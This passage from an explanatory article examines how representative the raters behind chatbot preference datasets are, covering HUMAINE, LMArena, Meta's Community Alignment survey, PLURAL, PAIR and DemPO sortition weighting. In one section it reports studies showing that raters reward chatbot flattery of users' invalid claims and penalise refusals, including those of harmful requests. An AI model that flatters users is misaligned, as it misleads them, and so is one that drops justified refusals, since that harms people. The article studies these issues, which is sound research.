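Petrova and colleagues compare HUMAINE's ranking only with HELM, a set of automated tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro came 13th, and not with LMArena's ranking. Other researchers could compare the two, since Prolific has released HUMAINE's data and LMArena has promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to release every vote behind the leaderboard from July 2025 onward. They would have to restrict both datasets to the same models and dates. Even then, a difference between the rankings could come from HUMAINE's longer conversations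 or less technical questions rather than from differences between the participants.

### What HUMAINE's weights leave out

HUMAINE's raters are also volunteers, who joined Prolific and then chose this task. The weights assume that 70-year-olds who do paid studies online have the same taste in chatbots as other 70-year-olds, including those who have never used one. In PRISM, places for people over 65 filled slowly, so HUMAINE's oldest group, "55 and over", may consist largely of people in their late fifties and sixties.

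The weights also don't cover gender or education. The paper describes the political weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about party, so those figures must come from a source the paper doesn't name.

The model also simplifies by adding the three adjustments together, which assumes that being over 55 changes a person's tastes by the same amount whatever their politics. The researchers tested this using the rate of ties. In the United States, the assumption held well for age and politics. In the United Kingdom, the tie rates for some combinations of ethnicity and politics differed from the prediction by as much as 8.5 percentage points, though a few of these groups were tiny. The test doesn't show whether the combinations change which chatbot people prefer.

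Prolific sells access to research participants, so it benefits if developers conclude that they need recruited samples. Arena has the opposite interest because it sells evaluations based on its volunteers' votes. Angelopoulos puts its annualized revenue at more than $100 million. He compares voting on the site to democracy and calls it the mechanism that "allows us to represent people". Neither company's interest makes its data wrong, but HUMAINE's claims are easier to check because its data file includes the raters' characteristics.

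HUMAINE is least informative about safety. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, raters declared a tie 65% of the time. Most had asked for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking, and they rarely requested anything a model might refuse.

### Refusals on LMArena and elsewhere

LMArena's voters did encounter refusals, and they disliked them. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find what people reward in a dataset without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of answers, the method converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then breaks this difference into 32 recurring features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such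 as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions that had an objectively correct answer.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 |
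| Anthropic's early data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Anthropic's early data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |

The sharpest conflict is between LMArena, where refusing hurt an answer's chances more than any other feature, and Anthropic's data, where refusing a violent or illegal request helped an answer win. PRISM's raters also marked down models that wouldn't engage, and Anthropic's raters disliked evasive answers to other questions, so LMArena's voters aren't the only ones who dislike refusals.

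This preference affects models trained on the votes. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on LMArena data and tested whether it could pick out the safe answer. It succeeded 8.9% of the time, while guessing would have scored 25%. After they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no loss on other tasks. Reversing votes also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leaderboard score by 112 points, enough to turn an even contest into one it would win about 66% of the time.

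By reversing votes, the researchers replaced the voters' judgment with their own, whereas reweighting would have estimated what a missing group would have chosen. A developer can reasonably reverse votes to enforce a safety standard, but it should describe the result as a standard and not as what the public prefers.

### Why the voters alone may not explain the difference

Movva and colleagues write the process that produces a preference dataset as a product of three parts:

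$$P(\text{prompt}) \times P(\text{two answers} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{choice} \mid \text{prompt, answers})$$

The datasets differ in all three. Suppose the same people judge two datasets, and they prefer a refusal 70% of the time when the request is dangerous and 10% of the time when it's harmless. If dangerous requests account for 20% of the refusals in one dataset and 90% in the other, refusals win 22% of the time in the first and 64% in the second. An analyst who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the datasets came from two groups of raters with opposite values.

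Movva and colleagues looked at the LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest and found models correctly refusing toxic requests, so overcautious models are not the full explanation. On LMArena, the person who makes a request also judges the refusal. Somebody who asks for sexual role-play presumably wants it, and people who would be appalled by the request never see it. Recruiting a representative sample wouldn't change this if each person still judged only answers to their own questions.

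The instructions differed just as much. LMArena voters decide for themselves what "better" means. For its data on harmful requests, Anthropic asked workers to provoke bad behavior and pick the more harmful of two answers, then recorded the other one as preferred. Those records show that the workers could recognize harm, but not which answer they would have wanted for themselves.

The same problem arises with flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that when a user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points on LMArena and 3 in Anthropic's data. They conclude that a measured preference depends on who is asked, which examples they see and what they are asked to judge.

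An experiment could separate these explanations. An auditor would take several hundred LMArena conversations in which one model refused and show them, with the same instructions, to other LMArena visitors and to a recruited sample. The auditor could then estimate the effect of having asked the question by comparing the original voters with the other visitors, and the effect of who visits LMArena by comparing those other visitors with the recruited sample. About 400 independent judgments from each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 10 points.

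## Community Alignment and PLURAL: more countries and more varied answers

Raters can choose only among the answers on their screens. Suppose a developer recruits a perfectly representative pool of 100 raters and shows them replies to the message "I'm struggling with a loss". Forty would prefer a reply that mentions their faith, and the other 60 would prefer a secular one. If the chatbot writes four secular replies, all 100 raters choose a secular reply, and the data don't show that 40 of them wanted something else. Reweighting the raters doesn't help, because nobody in any group could choose a reply that mentioned faith.

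The Bradley-Terry formula shows why. Split the score of an answer into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w\,v(y)$$

Here v(y) is 1 if the answer is religious and 0 if it is secular, w is the value raters place on religious content, and q covers everything else. The gap between two answers' scores is q(x,A) − q(x,B) + w[v(A) − v(B)]. If both answers are always secular, the last term is always zero, so every value of w fits the records equally well. In trial terms, w is the effect of a treatment that no patient received, so researchers can't estimate it. Overlap therefore has to hold for answers as well as for people.

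*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on serving people with different values, notes that a dataset with diverse participants can still let them express only a narrow range of opinions. Researchers at Meta have measured how narrow that range is.

### What Meta asked 15,000 people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the polling company YouGov of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for productivity tips, and chose the best of four answers.

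One of the four was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had the same model write the other three to differ in their values, with one answer at each end of a scale and a balanced one in between. For 70% of the requests, they used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll:

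- Traditional versus secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasize religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values emphasize reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change.
- Survival versus self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values favor diversity, gender equality, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

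A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. Each person's score on a scale was the average of these values across their choices.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, all since superseded, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly every model scored on the secular-rational side of one scale and the self-expression side of the other, while people's scores centered near the middle and spread in every direction. The models' English answers matched 41% of people's preference scores. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less consistently, and in Hindi some shifted toward traditional and survival values.

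### What the 41% measures

To calculate the figure, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the models. This doesn't mean that 59% of people dislike the models' answers.

Many participants liked the default answer best. Americans chose Llama's default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% expected by chance. The main analysis leaves these choices out because the default usually leaned toward self-expression or secular-rational values, which gave that side two of the four answers. But leaving them out also removes most of the American evidence that people were content with what a model normally writes.

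It also leaves few choices per person. An American would have seen about 14 requests on the two scales, and dropping the default choices leaves five or six, or roughly three per scale. Someone who picked at random among the three remaining answers three times would score below the midpoint 37% of the time and above it another 37%. Some of the spread in people's scores is therefore chance, and two people with the same values could end up in opposite corners of the chart. The models' scores are averages over many more answers and vary much less by chance, so comparing them with individual people's scores probably exaggerates the mismatch.

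The survey better supports the simpler claim that a substantial number of people in all five countries chose traditional or survival-oriented answers when offered them, and that the models seldom wrote such answers in English unless asked.

### Asking for four different answers

Developers usually produce the answers for raters by running a model several times with some randomness in its word choice. Each run is independent, so the answers are often similar. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four replies began with "Of course!" and most then asked what was on the user's mind.

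Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this with a single instruction asking a model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. GPT-4o suggested spending just five minutes on the task in one reply, and wrote that life isn't all about productivity in another.

Coverage of a value is the share of four-answer sets in which at least one answer expresses that value. On average across models, the new instruction raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%.

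Independent sampling would be an expensive way to get the same result. If each answer has a probability p of being traditional, the chance that a set of n contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Coverage of 15% with four answers implies that p is about 4%. Reaching 60% would then take about 23 answers per request, and more if some requests almost never produce a traditional answer. Making the model's choice of words more random didn't reliably help either.

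Even with the new instruction, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer. The values included also depend on the model, which may write a poor version of a view it rarely expresses. A rater who rejects a clumsy religious reply might accept a better-written one.

Asking raters is one way to find missing answers. In a preliminary study with about 200 people per country, the researchers invited participants to describe the answer they wanted if none of the answers offered suited them. Any developer could add this option to a rating task, then see which groups use it most and what they ask for.

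### Training on PRISM's prompts

To test whether the choice of answers affects what a model can learn, Zhang and colleagues took 5,463 opening prompts from PRISM for training and held back another 608 for testing. They paired the training prompts with three sets of answers: PRISM's original answers from 21 models, answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote independently, and answers that the same Llama model wrote with the new instruction.

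GPT-4o, rather than people, rated these answers, always choosing the one that best expressed a single assigned value, such as traditional values. The researchers trained Llama models on its choices, then had GPT-4o compare the trained and original models' answers to the test prompts. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model after direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model.

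| Value to be learned | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Collecting answers from 21 models hardly helped, because the models mostly leaned toward the same values. Deliberately varying the answers helped even with values that models already express, since a model can't learn to favor self-expression from two answers that express it equally. The other three training methods gave broadly similar results, though the gains for secular-rational values were often small.

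Because GPT-4o was the only judge, the differences in the table come from the answers and not from the people rating them. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn from real people, who are less consistent and care about more than one value at a time. The researchers consider their negative result, that ordinary answers are too alike, stronger than their evidence that the new method captures human preferences in general.

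These results also limit what the audit of PRISM can show. Even if PRISM's raters had been a perfect sample of American adults, their choices would show only what Americans preferred among the answers those 21 models produced.

### Who rated the released dataset

Meta also used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. Its raters did not come from the YouGov survey, and the dataset is not nationally representative.

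| | Survey | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15,000 | 3,603 |
| Recruited through | YouGov | A data-labeling vendor |
| Target population | Adults in each country | Users of generative AI in each country |
| Matched on | Age, gender, education, region, and race in the US | Age, gender and ethnicity, in a subset of 2,215 people |
| Requests | 60, all written in advance | Some written in advance, others by the raters |

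The vendor paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. It told raters to rely on their own opinions, not on what they thought the company wanted, the opposite of OpenAI's approach with InstructGPT. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so an auditor can see disagreement on the same question.

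Recruitment was harder than Meta expected. The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but not all of them took part. Many raters over 55 needed live video calls to use the software. In India, 69% of the raters were men and 74% were under 35. Meta ran a second round of recruitment aimed at underrepresented groups, then selected a balanced subset from each country, ranging from 225 people in France to 775 in India. In these subsets, the share of each age, gender and ethnic group is within ten percentage points of its target, and mostly within five.

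Education remained unbalanced. Only 9% of the balanced American subset had no education beyond secondary school, compared with more than a third of American adults, which gives a participation-to-prevalence ratio of about a quarter. The ratio would be higher for Meta's target, since people who use AI are probably better educated than the public. Raters also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor checked written explanations in English. Hindi speakers who knew no English could therefore take part in the survey but could not contribute to the dataset.

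### How PLURAL turns survey answers into preferences

Five countries are still a small part of the world, and recruiting raters in another 90 would be slow and expensive. Large values surveys already cover many of the other countries. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) argues that no other kind of data combines such broad coverage with standard questions and details about each respondent. But the respondents answered questions about work, family and politics and didn't judge chatbot answers.

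Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used language models to bridge this gap. They started with the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. Interviewers mostly questioned nationally representative samples face to face. The researchers produced their dataset as follows:

1. Sort the survey's questions into 59 groups and keep the 41 that concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. This drops questions such as whether elections are fair.
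2. Select 100 respondents in each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.
3. Give a language model one respondent's demographic details and answers to one group of questions. Ask it to write five realistic requests for advice, each with an answer that fits the respondent's values and another that conflicts with them.
4. Have a language model expand both answers into the kind of text a chatbot would write, keeping the position each one takes.

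In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The "preferred" answer advises against joining and recommends reporting the danger through official channels.

The researchers split the writing among three models to reduce the influence of any one of them. All of the text is in English. The paper reports roughly 500,000 records, although 2,000 respondents, 41 groups and five requests multiply to 410,000. Either way, each country's records come from 100 people. If those people split evenly on a survey question, the margin of error is about ten points, and generating more requests from the same answers doesn't reduce it. The researchers could reduce it by including more of the survey's respondents, since almost every country has at least 1,000.

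### How closely the trained models matched each country

Agarwal and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested each model against GLOBE, an older study that surveyed about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies and scored each society on nine cultural dimensions, such as deference to power and planning for the future. Each model responded to 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the responses from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. The error is the average gap between the model's scores and the country's.

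Training on PLURAL reduced this error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). For India, it fell from 1.30 points to 0.94, so the trained model was still off by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3%.

The survey answers seem to have added information that a language model's general impression of a country lacked. For India, the researchers also used the same procedure to generate data from invented Indian characters. With about 5,000 records from each source, the invented characters reduced the error by 7.0% and the real survey answers by 18.1%. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports a similar benefit from using individuals' real answers to predict national survey results, especially for countries whose values language models represent poorly.

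However, the average difference between the five trained models was only 18% of the average difference between the five countries' GLOBE scores. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a change that all five models shared, such as giving more weight to family or authority, and not from learning about each country. Scoring the model trained on Indian data against Japan's profile, and the model trained on Japanese data against India's, would help separate the two explanations.

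The researchers also recruited 176 evaluators through Prolific. Each saw ten dilemmas with answers from two models and judged which answer was more typical of values in their country. The table shows how often they picked the answer from the model trained on PLURAL.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| The same model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

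The results for Brazil and the overall comparison with Community Alignment are both statistically compatible with no difference. The researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the advantage on an average question is probably smaller. The evaluators were 74% male, and none of those in India or Brazil was 60 or older.

Evaluators can judge an answer typical of their country without wanting that answer themselves. Agarwal and colleagues also asked evaluators about their own values, but they analyze only the judgments about the country because they considered the sample too small to estimate the population's values from personal choices. This is sensible, but the published results therefore don't show whether people in these countries prefer the trained models.

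Prolific didn't have enough participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe, so nobody from either country judged the models. Synthetic data is most attractive where raters are hard to find, but it is also hardest to check there.

### Can a survey answer stand in for a rater?

PLURAL resembles the outcome modelling in the HIV case, but it has no observed outcomes, because none of its 2,000 respondents chose between two chatbot answers. It uses a language model to predict from a person's survey answers how that person would judge a piece of advice.

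The researchers checked 50 records by hand and found that 98% were faithful to the respondent's survey answers. This is good evidence that the language model followed its instructions, but not that the respondent would have chosen the "preferred" answer. The researchers instructed the model to take sides, which assumes that people want a chatbot to argue for what they already believe. Somebody who would never join an unofficial strike might still want to hear the case for and against joining one.

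Meta's survey gives another reason for doubt. Inglehart and Welzel's two scales clearly distinguish countries when pollsters ask about God, abortion or national pride. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same scales to everyday chatbot requests, people within each country differed a lot, but the five countries looked much alike. They concluded that researchers shouldn't assume social surveys apply directly to chatbots. PLURAL's requests are moral and personal dilemmas, where national differences may matter more, but that also needs testing with real choices.

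The *PRISM-X* experiment tested a similar assumption. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each returning PRISM rater, using the rater's demographic details and self-described values. After reading a rater's conversations with four chatbots, GPT-4o identified the rater's favorite 40.1% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The raters' own scores and rankings agreed on the favorite 68.8% of the time. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the chatbots, its accuracy fell to 32.3%.

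GPT-4o did much better on averages. Its estimates of the four chatbots' overall popularity correlated at 0.98 or higher with the real figures, although in one version it reversed the top two. This is only partly encouraging for PLURAL, because a simulator can get an overall ranking right by reproducing preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as for longer and more specific answers, without capturing how Zimbabweans differ from Brazilians. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might predict individuals better.

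Synthetic ratings are safer to use when a developer can correct them with human ratings. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a way to do this when a language model produces the ratings by playing people with particular characteristics. In the paper's simulations, averaging these synthetic ratings gave confidence intervals that missed the true figure too often. The intervals were more reliable when the researchers used the synthetic ratings as one input to an outcome model fitted to human ratings, then applied the doubly robust correction from the HIV case.

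Suppose a language model predicts that 60% of a country's survey respondents would choose answer A. The developer shows the same pair of answers to 200 people from that country. The model predicts 58% for this group, but 46% choose A, so its predictions are 12 points too high and the corrected estimate is 48%. If the 200 people aren't representative, the developer has to weight the model's errors before averaging them. Without any real choices from Malaysia or Zimbabwe, nobody can calculate this correction for either country. A local polling company could collect these choices, as YouGov did for Meta in India and Brazil.

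## PAIR and DemPO: reweighting raters before training

The weighting methods from the HIV case correct an estimate, such as the share of people who prefer answer A. But a developer wants a better chatbot, and correcting a percentage might make little difference to a model with billions of adjustable numbers. Two groups of researchers have tested this by training models on reweighted raters. One used a method called PAIR on classifiers that detect offensive tweets, and the other used a method called DemPO on small chatbots.

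### Copying labels from underrepresented raters

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) use Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which copies records until each group has its proper share.

In their example, half the population is type A, who are less inclined to call a tweet offensive, and half is type B, who are more inclined to. Each tweet has nine labels, six from type A raters and three from type B, so the pool shares are 2/3 and 1/3. The post-stratification weights are

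$$w_A = \frac{0.5}{2/3} = 0.75, \qquad w_B = \frac{0.5}{1/3} = 1.5.$$

A dataset can't contain three quarters of a label, so the researchers multiply both weights by 4/3, which gives 1 and 2. Type A labels stay as they are, and each type B label appears twice. The tweet now has 12 labels, six from each type.

A record that appears twice affects training the same way as one whose loss counts double, so the developer doesn't have to change the training software. But weights of 1 and 1.4 both round to 1, which corrects nothing, so the developer would first have to multiply them by five to get 5 and 7. Copying adds no information. By the formula for effective sample size, the 12 labels are equivalent to eight independent ones, slightly fewer than the nine that people supplied.

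### What changed in the tweet classifiers

The raters in this experiment were simulated. The researchers started with 3,000 real tweets, each with 12 real labels. They invented type A raters, who called a tweet offensive less often than the real raters had, and type B raters, who did so more often, by 5 to 30 percentage points. The table shows the effect of a 30-point shift on a tweet that half the real raters found offensive.

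| Dataset | Type A labels | Type B labels | Expected share calling it offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 | 40% |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 | 35% |
| Corrected by PAIR | 6 | 3, each counted twice | 50% |

Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each dataset. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of people who had said so. With the unbalanced datasets, this gap grew as the two types of rater disagreed more. With PAIR, it stayed about as small as with the balanced dataset.

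The F1 score, which measures the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no verdicts, hardly differed among the four datasets. A model that lowers its estimate from 75% to 65% still gives the same verdict, so a ten-point error affects F1 only for tweets near the cutoff. Calibration matters more for preference data, because a reward model's scores depend on the size of a majority and chatbot training then magnifies differences in score. An auditor who checked only how often a reward model picked the majority's choice could miss most of the damage from a skewed pool.

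PAIR brought no clear improvement for hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of labels. Over part of the range, the balanced dataset produced worse calibration than the unbalanced ones. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of the simulation. The design could have this effect because rates can't fall below zero. If 5% of real raters called a tweet hateful and the shift is 20 points, type B raters call it hateful 25% of the time and type A raters 0%, so a balanced pool averages 12.5%. The two unbalanced pools average 8.3% and 6.3%, which are closer to the original 5%.

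This problem disappears for tweets on which the real raters were nearly evenly split. On those tweets, PAIR seemed to help with hate speech too.

In the simulation, a rater's type was the only source of bias, so weighting by type was bound to correct the labels. The experiment adds evidence that corrected labels produce a better-calibrated model. A developer with real raters would first have to find out which characteristics explain the differences in their labels, which Eckman and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

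### How citizens' assemblies draw their members

DemPO (Democratic Preference Optimization) uses real people's choices. It takes its weights from sortition, the selection of representatives by lottery, which governments use to form citizens' assemblies. Two such assemblies led Ireland to legalize same-sex marriage and abortion.

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Organizers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who accept form a pool, which tends to contain too many graduates. The organizers then draw a panel from the pool by lottery, subject to quotas. For example, a panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age and education.

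Different lotteries can satisfy the same quotas. For example, a pool of ten people might have four women and four men with degrees, and one woman and one man without. If a panel of two must have one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate, every valid panel pairs either a female graduate with the male non-graduate or a male graduate with the female non-graduate. A lottery that always drew the first kind of pair would meet both quotas but give five of the ten people no chance of being chosen.

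Flanigan and colleagues' rule, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest selection probability in the pool as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In this example, it draws each kind of pair half the time, which gives each graduate a 1 in 8 chance of selection and each non-graduate a 1 in 2 chance. For one real assembly, which had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, an older algorithm gave some people a chance of no more than 0.03%, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%.

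When there is only one characteristic, LEXIMIN favors raters in the same proportions as post-stratification. To draw four younger and six older people from the pool of 80 younger and 20 older raters, it selects each younger rater with a probability of 4/80, or 5%, and each older rater with a probability of 6/20, or 30%. These probabilities have the same 1-to-6 ratio as the post-stratification weights of 0.5 and 3.

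LEXIMIN does little to limit high selection probabilities, so volunteers can sometimes guarantee themselves a place by misreporting their characteristics, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024). PRISM's raters had no reason to do this, because they described themselves before anyone thought of drawing a panel from them. But if a vendor announced that raters from scarce groups would get more work, some people would probably claim falsely to belong to those groups.

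### One panel, or the average of all panels

DemPO applied the lottery to PRISM in two ways. For the hard panel, it drew 145 raters and trained a chatbot only on their choices. For the soft panel, it kept every rater and weighted each by the probability that the lottery would select them.

On average, the two schemes have the same training objective. Write L_i(θ) for the average loss of a model θ on rater i's choices, S for the panel drawn, k for its size, and π_i for rater i's selection probability. Averaging the hard panel's loss over every panel the lottery might draw gives

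$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i(\theta)\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i P(i \in S)\,L_i(\theta)$$

$$= \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i\,L_i(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}(\theta).$$

The selection probabilities add up to k, because every panel has k members, so the last line is an ordinary weighted average.

The researchers set quotas on seven characteristics to match the American adult population. They used direct preference optimization to train the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned only to continue text. For comparison, they trained models on data from all of PRISM's raters and from a sample of 230 Americans that PRISM's researchers had rebalanced to match the census.

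### The public constitution they used as a test

For the test, the researchers needed an independent record of what Americans want from a chatbot. They used a list of 75 principles from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). AI developers call such a list a constitution and can train a model to prefer answers that follow it.

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools didn't allow matching on race. Participants suggested rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions, casting 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and unusable entries, leaving 275 statements.

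Participants in this panel had to have recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this rule had attracted junk submissions. Huang and colleagues thought the rule wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product have never discussed it, and they may want different things from it than people who have.

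The rule for keeping statements also favored agreement. The researchers used voting patterns to divide participants into two opinion groups, then multiplied the groups' rates of agreement. If 86% of each group agreed with a statement, it scored 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74, just above the cutoff of about 0.72. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agreed, it scored 0.57 and was excluded. This protects each group from principles it dislikes, but it also removes those that matter mainly to one side. Many of the remaining principles would be hard to oppose, such as choosing the response that is "most respectful" or "as smart as possible".

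Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's principles and the other using Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about as well at mathematics and language. Although those principles came from a near-representative sample, the model's answers to opinion questions were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum than the other model's, probably because it more often declined to take sides.

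### A clear win for the hard panel

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles. It then ranked the answers from five models by how well they followed the principle, repeating each ranking five times with the answers in a different order. The last column of the table shows how many of the other four models each model beat, on average.

| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Approximate uses of each pair | Rivals beaten, out of four |
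|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's census-matched Americans | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The soft panel's model won 52.0% of comparisons against the model trained on all raters (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%), and the hard panel's model won 61.8% (60.2% to 63.4%). The five models finished in the same order when the researchers repeated the experiment with smaller Llama models.

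The researchers concluded that a representative panel moves a chatbot closer to the values of a representative public. The later conference version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and makes the more cautious claim that the benefit of sortition is "dataset-dependent". Soft weighting was more competitive where drawing a hard panel meant discarding much of the better data.

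### Why the two schemes differ so much

The model trained on the hard panel led the model trained on all raters by 23.6 percentage points (61.8% to 38.2%), but the soft-panel model led it by only 4.0 (52.0% to 48.0%). If representation explained these results, the soft panel should have done at least as well as the hard panel, because its weights describe the average of all possible panels, whereas the hard panel is a single draw. On a question that divides people evenly, a panel of 145 has a margin of error of about eight points, so two panels that both meet the quotas could easily favor different answers.

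The panel of 145 that the researchers drew may by chance have contained unusually good conversations, and the published intervals don't account for this. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, which shows how much the result depends on the questions and the judge, but not how much it would change with a different panel of the same size.

Repetition could also have contributed. The researchers gave every model the same number of training steps, so they used each of the hard panel's pairs about 20 times and each pair in the full dataset twice. The ranking in the table follows the number of repetitions almost exactly. All five models started from one that had not been trained to hold a conversation, and more repetitions of a small, consistent set of examples might improve such a model's answers regardless of who supplied the examples.

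One of the researchers' checks counts against this. They retrained the models for the two smaller groups with fewer steps, so that the models' weights changed about as much as those of the other models. This cut the repetitions to about 12 for the hard panel and 7 for the census-matched Americans, and the models' scores barely changed. But they didn't train on either group with only two repetitions, or on the full dataset with 12, so the check doesn't settle the comparison between the hard and soft panels.

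The soft weights may also have had little effect on training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and made mistakes on one animal count up to 256 times as much as mistakes on the other. The weights had a strong effect at first, but for most settings the effect had vanished by the end of 1,000 passes through the data. A large network can learn to classify every training image correctly, and once it does, it no longer has to trade mistakes on one animal against mistakes on the other. Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they trained a language model to recognize paraphrases.

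PAIR's classifiers couldn't match every rater this way because each tweet had conflicting labels. In PRISM, nearly every pair of answers has only one rater, so a model can learn each rater's choice without contradicting another's. Two passes over the data are probably too few for the weights' effect to fade completely, so this is at most part of the explanation. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also summarizes later theoretical results showing that weights influence which solution a network reaches and how well it performs on new data.

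The makeup of the hard panel casts further doubt on the researchers' explanation. Its quotas described American adults, but only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's American sample. Another 27 came from the British sample, and the rest from elsewhere. The researchers drew from the whole pool because they worried there were too few Americans to fill the quotas. Yet this panel's model beat the one trained on 230 census-matched Americans in 57.6% of comparisons, on a test of principles written by Americans. If resemblance to the American public were the main cause, we would expect the model trained on the census-matched Americans to win.

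The researchers suggest that LEXIMIN may have covered scarce groups better because it gives no one a near-zero chance of selection. But those chances apply only to the lottery that draws the panel. The model then learns only from the raters who were drawn.

The most useful control would be a panel of 145 raters drawn at random from PRISM without quotas. It would match the hard panel in size, amount of repetition and, roughly, number of pairs, but it would be no more representative than the pool. The first version of the study doesn't include one in the main experiment or the appendices. The conference version's abstract mentions tests of different panel sizes and weighting functions, but not a random panel. One panel of each kind wouldn't be enough, because either could do well by chance. Ten random panels and ten with quotas would give a fair comparison, and each training run needs only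 one graphics processor.

The test is also a weak measure of representation. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged the answers, and no person took part. Its five rankings of each set of answers agreed well, but that shows only that it judges consistently. Since the constitution leaves out most divisive principles, a high score may reflect clear and polite answers more than the values of any particular group. The 52.0% for soft weighting is a small effect on this test, but it comes from the fairer comparison, because both models trained on the same pairs the same number of times.

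### A 2% minority stays at 2%

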